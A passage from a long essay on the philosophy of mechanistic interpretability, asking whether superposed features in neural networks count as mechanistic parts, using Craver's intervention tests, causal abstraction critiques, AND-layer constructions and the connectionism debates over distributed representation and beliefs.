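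This weakens the experiment as a reply to Fodor and McLaughlin. Lormand counts the activation of some of a network's nodes as a literal part of the network's overall state. By that standard, a code with a group of units for each position has parts that stand for words, and a defender of the classical view could accept the network as a small classical system.

Van Gelder's thesis, *Distributed Representation*, identifies distribution with superposition, meaning that several contents share the same resources. Under this definition, mostly separate groups would not be a clear case of distributed representation. He developed the idea in "What is the 'D' in 'PDP'?" (1991; PDP is parallel distributed processing). According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he thought the definition excluded many kinds of representation but covered nearly all the standard examples of distribution.

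Superposition in this older sense doesn't require more features than dimensions. If two perpendicular features share the same two neurons, Van Gelder would count them as superposed, but Shi and colleagues would not. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, divides the older idea into composition and superposition. Chalmers's codes illustrate composition because they combine reusable contributions from words, but they give little evidence of superposition in the current sense.

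### Holistic computation

Connectionists called operations like Chalmers's "holistic", but Hammerton found that they had never defined the term clearly. Chalmers described the transformation as direct because it didn't extract the words first. Lonnie Chrisman, who trained similar networks to translate between English and Spanish, described inference "in a gestalt fashion" that didn't access the data's constituents. Blank, Meeden and Marshall described acting on a whole structure in one step, but didn't specify what counts as a step. Hammerton's main complaint was that these descriptions confuse changes to the representation with changes to the thing it represents. For example, a machine might update every number in a representation at once even if each number concerned only one word.

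Balogh inferred from the separate groups of units that Chalmers's network was not computing holistically. Hammerton disagreed and proposed that a computation is holistic if it acts on all of an object's constituents at the same time, without having to search for them. This definition doesn't require distributed codes, so it covers some classical systems as well as neural networks, such as a parallel computer that moves every item of an array at once.

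The definition is clear, but it makes holistic computation commonplace, because every ordinary network layer acts on all its inputs at once. The definition also makes whether Chalmers's network counts as holistic depend on its hardware. Hammerton concedes that the simulation ran on a sequential machine, which processed the units one after another, and says the network would be holistic if someone built it as a parallel device.

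It also doesn't show whether the transforming network extracts the words implicitly. The 13 hidden neurons are enough to hold the three words in separate groups, and if the input code already separates them, the network may do little more than copy each group to a new place. Correct outputs can't rule this out. Testing for it would require changing some of the hidden neurons and checking whether, for instance, only the subject of the decoded sentence changed.

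### Sentences and sparse features

The AND layers of Hänni and colleagues and of Adler and Shavit have too few neurons for this kind of extraction. Chalmers's sentences always had three of 15 word-and-position features active, while the newer designs may have two active out of a million. This sparsity makes it possible to prove limits on interference, whereas the evidence for Chalmers's transforming network is its performance on 50 sentences.

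An older design by Tony Plate comes closer to the new ones. It assigns a vector p₁, p₂ or p₃ to each position and binds a word to its position with circular convolution (written ⊛), which combines two vectors into one of the same length. The code for a sentence is the sum

p₁ ⊛ John + p₂ ⊛ loves + p₃ ⊛ Michael.

Each position vector has an approximate inverse, written p*. Convolving the whole code with p₃ ⊛ p₁* + p₁ ⊛ p₃* therefore moves John to position 3 and Michael to position 1 without extracting either name, though it adds some noise. It also turns "loves" into noise, so Hammerton's example of such a swap is wrong to keep the other items in place. Adding a term to preserve the verb would also leave copies of the names in their old positions. Adler and Shavit's merged matrix avoids this problem because it can send each feature's codeword to a different place.

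The new AND layers provably respond correctly to constituents that have no units of their own. This refutes the claim that compressed constituents must regain separate units before they can affect the result. It also answers a reviewer, quoted by Fodor and McLaughlin, who asked whether a mechanism could be "sensitive to the imaginary components" of a vector without making them explicit. Fodor and McLaughlin were willing to grant that such a network might be possible, though, and their objection about necessity remains.

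Universal AND partially answers that objection. A wide enough layer that provides the AND of "the subject is John" and "the object is Michael" also provides the AND with the names swapped, without separate wiring. But this guarantee comes from how the weights are chosen, not from superposition. A designer could build one of Adler and Shavit's layers to provide only one of the two ANDs. An explanation of human systematicity would also have to show that brains develop something like a universal AND layer.

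The new designs also don't replace the recursive part of a RAAM. They work with a fixed list of features, so John as subject and John as object must be separate features, and a clause inside another clause needs further features for its own subject and object. Tensor product representations, from the same period as RAAMs, similarly give each combination of word and position its own pattern. A RAAM can instead reuse the same encoder at every level of the tree. The proofs about sparse features don't show how accurately a network could reuse an encoder this way, or whether it could transform deeply nested sentences without unpacking them.

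## Are individual features parts of the mechanism?

A feature can be part of a network's mechanism even if it shares all its neurons with other features. To count as a part, it has to carry some of the input's influence on the behaviour we want to explain. By this standard, the ANDs in Adler and Shavit's designed layers are parts, and so are the features of the small network that learned 100 ReLUs. The ANDs that can be read from a random layer are not parts, because nothing uses them. There is better evidence that features are parts as stored values than as separate operations, because the neurons that do the computing serve many features at once.

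### Tests for being a part

Some parts of a system may not belong to its mechanism. *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* gives the example of an accelerating car, where the mechanism includes the engine and the accelerator but not the mud-flaps. A mechanism is therefore always a mechanism for some behaviour. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) point out in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that there is no mechanism of a worm, only mechanisms for things the worm does, such as backing away from a touch on the head.

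Carl Craver proposed a test for parts, mutual manipulability, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the component. Each change has to be an ideal intervention, a concept from the philosopher James Woodward. To test whether X affects Y, an ideal intervention changes X without affecting Y by any other route, so that any resulting change in Y is due to X.

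Critics objected that nobody can intervene on a behaviour in this way. The behaviour consists of what the parts do, so any change to it also changes some of the parts directly. Craver and colleagues responded by treating the behaviour as a process that runs from an input to an output. In their revised test, researchers who suspect that a neuron helps the worm back away carry out three experiments:

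- They touch the worm while silencing the neuron, and the worm fails to back away or does so differently.
- They stimulate the neuron without touching the worm, and it backs away.
- They touch the worm without interfering, and the neuron fires as the worm backs away.

The activity that researchers produce or prevent must also be of the same kind and in the same range as the neuron's normal activity. For example, touching the worm makes the neuron fire faster, but never fast enough to kill the neuron, as extreme stimulation can.

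A component that passes the test lies causally between the input and the output, but some parts of a mechanism fail it. If we remove one kidney, the other takes over its work, so the first experiment shows no effect. The bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal spindle is essential, but pedalling doesn't change it. A network's weights and biases are like the bracket because they stay the same whatever the input is.

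In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) object that the revised test can't show that something is not a part. They also describe a component that passes all three experiments without carrying influence from the input to the output. The input affects this component only in some circumstances, and the component affects the output only in others. They suggest keeping the circumstances fixed, blocking the other routes and checking whether the input still affects the output. This is hard in a brain but fairly easy in an artificial network, where researchers can repeat an input exactly and set any activation to any value.

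### Parts that share neurons

None of these tests requires a part to have a location that no other part shares. Craver's original version required a component to be inside the system, but the revised version drops even this condition as uninformative. Craver and colleagues also allow one component to contribute at several stages of a process, as the heart does in circulation.

Philosophers who apply these ideas to AI explicitly allow parts spread over many neurons. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study trained networks as biologists study organisms, by working out which components do what and how they work together. They count any structure that serves a specific function as a component, including a distributed representation. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, likewise lists activation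 patterns alongside neurons, layers and circuits. A practical reason for allowing distributed parts, mentioned in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), is that individual neurons and weights often don't correspond to clear functions.

Overlap makes it harder to change one part without changing another. In the example with three feature directions in a plane, the directions add up to zero, so subtracting feature 3's direction from an empty input gives (0.5, 0.87), the same result as switching on features 1 and 2. We can't tell from the activations which of these we did. Whenever there are more features than dimensions, some combination of changes to the features cancels out, so the features can't all vary independently.

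The problem is smaller if we only consider inputs that are sparse enough. With at most two of the three features on, there are seven possible combinations, and each gives different activations. Switching a single feature on or off therefore has an unambiguous result. We can change superposed features independently, but only while the input stays this sparse.

### A designed AND

In the larger example of Adler and Shavit's AND layer, features 3 and 6 together switch on the 20 neurons in the codeword for their AND. If we force these neurons to 0, later layers get no signal that the AND is true. If we force them to 1 while features 3 and 6 are off, later layers compute as if the AND were true. Both values are normal for these neurons, so the results match and the AND passes the test.

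Forcing the neurons on also gives about 2,000 overlapping ANDs a false value of 0.05. The thresholding layers remove this almost completely, so later layers receive almost the same input as if only one AND had changed. The simple design that Hänni and colleagues use for comparison has a separate neuron for each AND, so it has no such side effects.

### A readable AND in a random layer

Suppose a layer has 600 neurons with random weights and receives 1,000 features. If we switch on features 1 and 2, the read-off for their AND rises from about 0 to about 1, so the AND responds to the input. But if no later layer uses the read-off, changing it does not affect any output. The AND therefore fails the two experiments that interfere with the component.

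Craver's book discusses a similar case, which Baumgartner and Casini quote. Blood flow in parts of the brain increases when people perform a mental task, but preventing the increase doesn't stop them from performing it. Craver concluded that the increase isn't part of the mechanism. His stated rule from 2007 is more cautious, because it counts a component as irrelevant only if changing the component doesn't affect the behavior and changing the behavior doesn't affect the component. That rule leaves open whether the readable AND is part of the mechanism, but the blood-flow example seems the better guide.

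If we added a later layer that used this AND, the AND would become part of the mechanism, although nothing in the random layer had changed. The AND would still be difficult to change by itself. The layer has 499,500 ANDs but only 600 neurons, so at most 600 of the read-offs can vary independently. Raising one by 1 typically shifts each of the others up or down by about 0.04.

### The trained ReLU network

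In the network from *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, a positive input activates the neurons in its feature's codeword, as the third experiment requires. The codeword swap test serves as the second experiment, because artificially activating a feature's codeword makes that feature's output the largest. The activations used in the swap come from real inputs, so they are in the normal range.

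Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't report silencing whole codewords, but the result follows from the network's design. If only one feature is on, silencing its codeword leaves all 50 neurons off. The network has no biases, so every output is zero. The features therefore pass all three experiments.

Changing one feature's codeword also disturbs other outputs, because up to about 54 of the other 99 features share a neuron with that feature. The side effects are therefore larger than those of the designed ANDs. No later layer removes these errors, and only the output weights use the codewords.

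A codeword can still be part of the mechanism for its own output, since the test doesn't require a part to affect only one thing. Mechanisms are defined by what they produce, so we can describe 100 mechanisms that share 50 neurons. But these mechanisms affect one another, so we can't describe the whole network by listing them as if they ran independently.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives three criteria, taken from Harding, for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property by inserting false information. The trained network meets all three. In the swap test, for example, it receives one feature and responds as if it had received another. An AND that can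 be read from the activations but that no later layer uses meets only the first criterion.

### Stored values and operations

The tests show that something lies between the input and the output, but they don't show whether it performs an operation or only carries a value. Craver and colleagues distinguish entities, such as neurons, from their activities, such as firing. A feature is neither, so calling it a part is shorthand for saying that the pattern of activity carrying it is a part.

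Something that carries a signal can be part of a mechanism. Glutamate, for example, is part of the worm's response to touch because it carries signals between cells. A stored feature plays a comparable role when a later layer responds to it.

To say that a feature also has its own operation, we need to find something that performs that operation. In Adler and Shavit's AND layer, the codeword for 3 AND 6 performs it, because each of the codeword's neurons adds the signals from features 3 and 6 and subtracts 1. The features themselves only supply the values. The neurons also add in signals from other features, but the design keeps these rare enough for the AND to be correct.

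The ReLU network is a less clear case. Suppose feature 1 has the value 0.5, feature 2 has the value −0.5, and their codewords share a neuron to which both have a weight of 0.34. The neuron receives 0.17 from feature 1 and −0.17 from feature 2, so it stays off. It should have contributed to the output for feature 1, but feature 2 cancelled the signal, so that output depends on the other neurons in feature 1's codeword. The neuron applied a single ReLU to the sum, not one to each feature. The two features have separate stored values, but it is harder to say that they have separate operations.

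### Is there only one correct set of features?

Researchers know the features of these small networks in advance, but they have to discover those of a language model, and different methods find different features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists couldn't see but posited to explain their observations. They add that researchers' assumptions affect which features they find. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder, for instance, assume that features are sparse and correspond to directions, and with some versions they also assume that weakly active features are seldom important. Shi and colleagues report that an autoencoder can score well even if it splits one of the network's features into several.

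The matching condition is some evidence that features belong to the network and not only to our description of it, because it rules out some alternative descriptions. Suppose we replace two true-or-false features, f₁ and f₂, with their sum and their difference, which contain the same information. To set the sum to 1 while keeping the difference at 0, we would have to set both features to ½, which never happens on a real input. The original features don't have this problem, since each can be on or off whatever the other is.

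This reply is weaker when features can take any value. In the ReLU network, both features can equal ½, so the sum and the difference can also vary separately. They rarely do, because each feature is active on only 2% of inputs, so a given pair is active together on only 4 inputs in 10,000. The case for the original features here depends on how often values occur together, so it is a matter of degree.

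Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation to predict the activations at every layer, not just the output. This excludes explanations that reach the right answer by the wrong steps, but it can't help us choose between two sets of features that are linear combinations of each other, because both sets predict the same activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network has a unique underlying explanation on a given set of inputs, but accept that the most useful explanation depends on how much precision we need.

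The set of features may also not be unique because we can divide features more or less finely. "Mentions a dog" might pass all the tests, and so might "mentions a poodle" and "mentions a spaniel". These descriptions are compatible because parts can have parts, just as the worm's neurons contain receptors. Two sets of features would conflict if they overlapped without either subdividing the other and both passed equally well. Interventions might then give us no reason to prefer one set.

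The weights of the trained ReLU network determine which neurons serve which feature. Designed codewords work about as well in this network as the ones it learned, so another network could assign neurons to features differently, but that would be a different solution rather than a different description of the same one.

### Interventions the network would never encounter

Testing whether a network uses the AND of two features may require making the AND true while one of the features is off, which no input can do. The result can still be evidence about how the network normally works, because the matching condition only requires the component itself to be in a normal state, even if that state never normally occurs alongside everything else happening in the system. Biologists do the same kind of test when they stimulate a touch neuron in a worm that nobody has touched.

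The objection is more serious if the component itself ends up in an abnormal state. In the random layer with 600 neurons, the smallest change that raises the read-off for an AND by 1 adds about 0.23 to half the neurons and subtracts about 0.23 from the other half. If only one feature is on, about 300 neurons are at zero, and the change would push about 150 of them below zero. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so a later layer might respond to these negative values rather than to the AND.

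We can avoid abnormal values by copying activations from a different input. If the code is dense, we have to copy the whole layer, which also replaces every other feature. With sparse codewords, we can copy a few neurons and leave the rest unchanged, as the swap test does. We can therefore show more easily that a feature is part of the mechanism when its codeword is small, and some of the difficulty with dense codes may come from our methods rather than from the network.

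### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

The most general objection is that a researcher with a flexible enough method could find any parts in any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for causal abstraction, a common way to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm.

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers first choose an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new set of variables, and assign some of these to each variable in the algorithm. They then run the network on one input, but replace the variables assigned to one algorithm variable with the values they have on a second input. They make the same swap in the algorithm. If the network and the algorithm keep giving the same answer after such swaps, the researchers conclude that the network implements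 the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input, that for any given output each layer has a state that produces it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly speaking, the map can then identify the inputs involved and look up a state that gives the algorithm's answer, so the map contains the algorithm regardless of how the network computes.

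They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model was given sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other, and it had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. With a flexible map, the algorithm fitted Pythia models perfectly, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

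These maps did poorly on sentences with names that weren't in their training data, so testing on new kinds of input can expose some false matches. Another safeguard is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model tested, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only after the model had learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues say they have no principled argument for preferring linear maps, and some linear maps scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Researchers also have no agreed way to decide how much accuracy justifies a more complicated map.

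Work on superposition already assumes linear read-offs, so it avoids the worst of this problem. Linearity alone isn't enough, since a random layer has linear read-offs for half a million ANDs. The codeword examples have a further advantage, because nobody fitted the codewords to make an intervention succeed. Adler and Shavit chose theirs when they built the layer, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took theirs from the input weights before running the swap test. The objection is stronger for language models, where researchers usually have to fit feature directions to data.

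Causal abstraction in this form also has trouble with superposition. A reversible map turns a layer's 50 neurons into 50 new variables, and each variable in the algorithm needs at least one of these that it doesn't share. The ReLU network has 100 features, so they can't all be separate variables in the same abstraction. We could test them one at a time or in small groups, but to describe all 100 together we would need a definition that lets variables overlap and allows for the small errors this causes.

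## Is the computation integrated at the level of operations?

We can easily divide a layer into neurons, because each neuron has its own weights and none affects the others in the layer. It is harder to divide it into the functions it computes, such as the AND of features 1 and 2. In the universal AND layer with 600 neurons, the ANDs work almost independently when two or three features are active. When about ten features are active, the ANDs interfere with one another as strongly as they respond to their own features.

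### Component systems and integrated systems

In the first two chapters of their book, starting with *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, Bechtel and Richardson sort systems by how much each part's behaviour depends on the rest. In an aggregative system, such as a moving herd, the parts' organisation hardly matters. In a component system, the organisation matters, but each part still works by its own internal principles, so researchers can study it separately. In an integrated system, the organisation helps determine what each part does, for instance through feedback or because the parts correct one another. For example, mitochondria were once independent organisms, but biologists can't now explain how they function without considering the cell around them.

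Component systems are the ones Simon calls nearly decomposable. Bechtel and Richardson call integrated systems "minimally decomposable", and they think researchers can only find out which kind a system is by assuming that it is decomposable and checking how well this assumption predicts its behaviour. They also adopt William Wimsatt's suggestion to measure the strength of interactions within parts relative to those between parts. This measure estimates how wrong a decomposition's predictions are likely to be.

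Bechtel and Richardson discuss interconnected networks separately from integrated mechanisms, in the part of their book called "Emergent Mechanism". In his later paper, Bechtel argues that connectionist networks can divide up their work. He cites an experiment by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto, who trained three small networks together with a gating network that selected which of them should respond. The networks had two tasks, reporting a letter's location and reporting its identity. During training, one network came to handle locations and another identities, although nobody had assigned them these tasks. But each task had its own neurons, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when functions share them.

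By these standards, a ReLU layer is not an integrated system if its parts are neurons. Neurons in the same layer don't exchange signals, and each responds to its input according to its own weights and bias. The answer is less clear if the parts are codewords. Bechtel and Richardson allow a part to be spread through a system, but they require it to have a function that makes sense in isolation, and a codeword shares each of its neurons with thousands of other codewords.

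### Three views of a shared neuron

Each of the 600 neurons connects to about 100 of the 1,000 features and outputs ReLU(n − 1) when n of those 100 are on. Each neuron helps compute about 5,000 ANDs. There are three plausible views of what it does.

On the simulation view, suggested by Elhage and colleagues, a trained network may imitate an imagined, much larger network with the same features and no interference. Here the larger layer would have 499,500 neurons, one for each pair, and the shared neuron would stand in for about 5,000 of them. Each neuron in the larger layer performs a single operation, so decomposition succeeds at that level. Elhage and colleagues consider this sparse structure the "ground truth" for their own small networks, not just a useful interpretation.

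On the shared-operation view, the neuron's only operation is to apply one ReLU to one sum. It responds the same way to any two of its 100 features, so no part of the operation is specific to the AND of features 1 and 2.

On the near-decomposability view, the ANDs aren't separate, but they behave almost as if they were while few features are active.

We can compare these views by checking when a shared neuron gives the same output as separate neurons would give in total.

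| Connected features that are on | Output of the shared neuron | Total output of separate neurons, one per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 |

The outputs are identical as long as no more than two of the neuron's features are on. With three on, three ANDs are true but the neuron outputs 2, and nothing in the neuron determines how to divide this between them. In general,

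ReLU(n − 1) = (true pairs) − (true triples) + (true sets of four) − …

Treating the neuron as a collection of pairwise ANDs keeps the first term and drops the others. Bechtel and Richardson use an example from genetics to show how much such interactions complicate an explanation. If ten genes each come in two versions and organisms inherit them independently, ten frequencies describe a population. If organisms tend to inherit certain versions together, the description needs 1,023 frequencies, one for each of the 1,024 combinations except the last, which follows from the rest. Similarly, the 1,000 features in our layer form about half a million pairs but about 166 million triples.

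We also have trouble using the simulation view to predict what happens when we damage the layer. Deleting the neuron for features 1 and 2 from the larger layer removes one AND. The closest equivalent in the small layer is to silence the six or so neurons that these features share. This also weakens the signal of about 30,000 other ANDs by about a sixth on average. We would seldom notice the change on a sparse input, because almost all of those ANDs are false.

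### How nearly decomposable is the layer?

The neurons in a layer don't interact with each other, so we can't use Wimsatt's measure, which compares interactions within parts with interactions between them. We can instead compare how strongly the read-off for an AND responds to its own features and to other features. If feature 1 is on, switching on feature 2 raises the read-off for their AND by 1. Switching on any other feature raises it by only 0.1 on average, but these effects add up when several other features are on.

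The table shows averages for a false AND with one of its features on. The ratio is the AND's own influence divided by the total influence of the other active features. The last column is the percentage of switched-on neurons that have exactly two of their features on, which means their output belongs to a single AND.

| Other active features | Reading of the false AND | Reading of a true AND on the same input | Own influence ÷ outside influence | Switched-on neurons serving one true AND |
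|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 93% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2 | 86% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1 | 70% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 45% |

If a later layer treats readings above one half as true, a typical false AND reaches the threshold with five other features active. With ten, its reading is what a true AND should give. By this measure, the layer is nearly decomposable with one or two other features active and clearly not decomposable with ten.

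However, the average reading of a true AND stays 0.9 above that of a false one, because interference raises both. A later layer that also received the number of active features could raise its threshold to match, but individual readings would still scatter around the averages. For a pair that shares six neurons, the typical scatter of the false reading is about 0.27 with five other active features and 0.39 with ten. With a hundred times as many neurons and the same connection probability, the scatter would be a tenth as large, so a threshold that adjusts to the input could separate true ANDs from false ones with many more features active.

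This adjustment relies on the second half of Simon's definition, which allows the parts of a nearly decomposable system to depend on one another, but only in aggregate. In a very wide layer, the false reading depends almost entirely on how many other features are active. In the 600-neuron layer, it also depends on which ones are active. About half of the other features share none of a pair's six neurons and don't affect its read-off when one feature of the pair is on. About a third share one neuron and raise the read-off by a sixth, and the rest raise it by a third or more.

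### What happens over several layers

Simon's definition distinguishes the short run from the long run. In a network without feedback, successive layers take the place of time, so a result about one layer covers only the short run.

In the hand-coded test that packed many small networks into a large one, an active small network could change an inactive one's readout within one layer by at most a sixth of its own signal. A layer with few active networks therefore looks nearly decomposable. But errors still built up from layer to layer, so limited overlap alone didn't keep the small networks independent.

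Rounding and thresholding layers can prevent this. They do more than Simon's definition requires, because they remove the interactions completely instead of letting them average out. These layers work only if the errors are still small when they are applied, so the computation has to be nearly decomposable between corrections. This is a reason to expect deep networks that compute accurately in superposition to be nearly decomposable, although the argument is based on known designs and training might find another solution.

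### Do superposed beliefs have separate effects?

Philosophers had a similar dispute about beliefs. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if certain connectionist models of memory are correct, beliefs don't exist, but they took no position on whether the models are correct. (Eliminativism is the claim that something a theory refers to, such as witches or phlogiston, doesn't exist.)

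Their argument starts from what they call propositional modularity. According to everyday psychology, each belief is a separate state with its own meaning, and it can affect what a person does on one occasion and play no role on another. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he infers that the butler is lying. Clouseau may have used either belief or both, and everyday psychology assumes that there is a fact about which he used.

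Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden neurons and one output to judge 16 statements true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas". Every judgement involved many weights and hidden neurons, and every weight helped store many statements. The researchers concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of a particular statement played a role in a judgement. They trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference represented the extra statement.

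Gary Cottrell, Adrian Cussins and others objected that a belief is the pattern of activation that a statement produces in the hidden neurons. Ramsey and colleagues replied that this pattern exists only while the network is processing the statement, whereas people keep their beliefs when they aren't using them. Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, roughly, that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the same weights underlie all these dispositions, so one can't be active while the others are idle.

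Another objection was that the network might store each statement separately in a code nobody had noticed. Ramsey and colleagues had no proof that this was impossible, and they conceded that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely.

Codewords form a code of this kind. In the larger example of Adler and Shavit's design, adding one AND to the list changes only about 800 of the ten billion weights in the matrix that computes the ANDs. Stored ANDs can also be active or idle. When only features 1 and 2 are on in the 600-neuron layer, about six neurons are on and the rest output zero, so it makes sense to ask which stored ANDs contributed to the result.

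Comparing two trained networks is also a poor test of whether memories are separate. Two networks trained on the 100 ReLUs could give the same features different codewords, so their weights would differ throughout even though each network had an identifiable codeword for every feature. In both networks, each feature would still have strong weights to and from a small group of neurons, and we could describe this shared property without saying which neurons they are. This weakens a further claim by Ramsey and colleagues, that networks storing the same fact share no property that a connectionist theory could use in a general law.

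A network could do Ramsey and colleagues' task without storing any statement individually. The input has eight digits for the animal and eight for the property. In this code, every property that belongs to the mammals has at least four 1s, and every property that belongs to fish has at most three. Two hidden neurons are therefore enough to classify every statement as true or false. One switches on if the animal is a fish or the property has at least four 1s, and the other switches on only if both are true. The statement is true when the first neuron is on and the second is off. This rule also gives the right answers for "Fish have eggs" and for the two new statements that Ramsey and colleagues used to show that their network could generalise. The trained network may have found a different solution.

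The argument applies better to dense codes. In the network that learned universal AND, every neuron contributes to every AND, so no group of neurons is active for one AND and idle for the rest. Part of the Clouseau example is also a problem for sparse codes. In a layer without feedback, an AND is active whenever it is true. If one AND detects the lie about the hotel and another detects the lie about the train, both send signals to the next layer when both are true. We could silence each codeword in turn to test whether the other is enough for the conclusion, but the layer itself can't use only one when both are true. A network would need an additional mechanism for that, such as a gate.

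### What evidence would distinguish the three views?

When only two features are active, the three views differ only in the level they describe, so all three can be true of the same layer. They agree on the activation of every neuron and the value of every read-off. The simulation view describes the functions, the shared-operation view describes the neurons, and the near-decomposability view describes how well the functions match what the neurons do.

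The simulation view and the shared-operation view differ when three of a neuron's features are on and it outputs 2 instead of 3. On the simulation view this is an error, while on the shared-operation view the neuron has done what it always does. We can't tell which view is right from the output alone, but we might be able to from the rest of the network. If later layers consistently restore the values that the larger network would have had, the network's own organisation gives us a reason to call the difference an error. The rounding and thresholding designs do restore these values. The plateaus in language models would be evidence of the same thing only if researchers could show that the models correct individual features.

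The shared-operation view gains support if some neurons are needed only because other neurons are shared. Elhage and colleagues found an example in their absolute-value network, where one neuron suppresses interference that another causes and would be unnecessary without that interference. Bechtel and Richardson associate this kind of mutual correction with integrated systems, although here it happens where the two neurons' signals combine in the outputs, not through feedback. Dense codes also favour the shared-operation view, because silencing a few neurons slightly weakens every function instead of removing one. These codes can still give accurate read-offs on sparse inputs, so the functions' stored values can be nearly independent even when no separate operations produce them.

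Researchers could test near-decomposability by gradually activating more unrelated features and measuring when they begin to interfere with a function. The interference should grow with the number of active features, and features that share more neurons with the function should interfere more. Abrupt failure after only one or two additions, or interference that stayed large on the sparsest inputs, would count against near-decomposability. Applying the result to a language model would require knowing how many features are active on ordinary text, since the same layer can be nearly decomposable with three active features but not with twenty.
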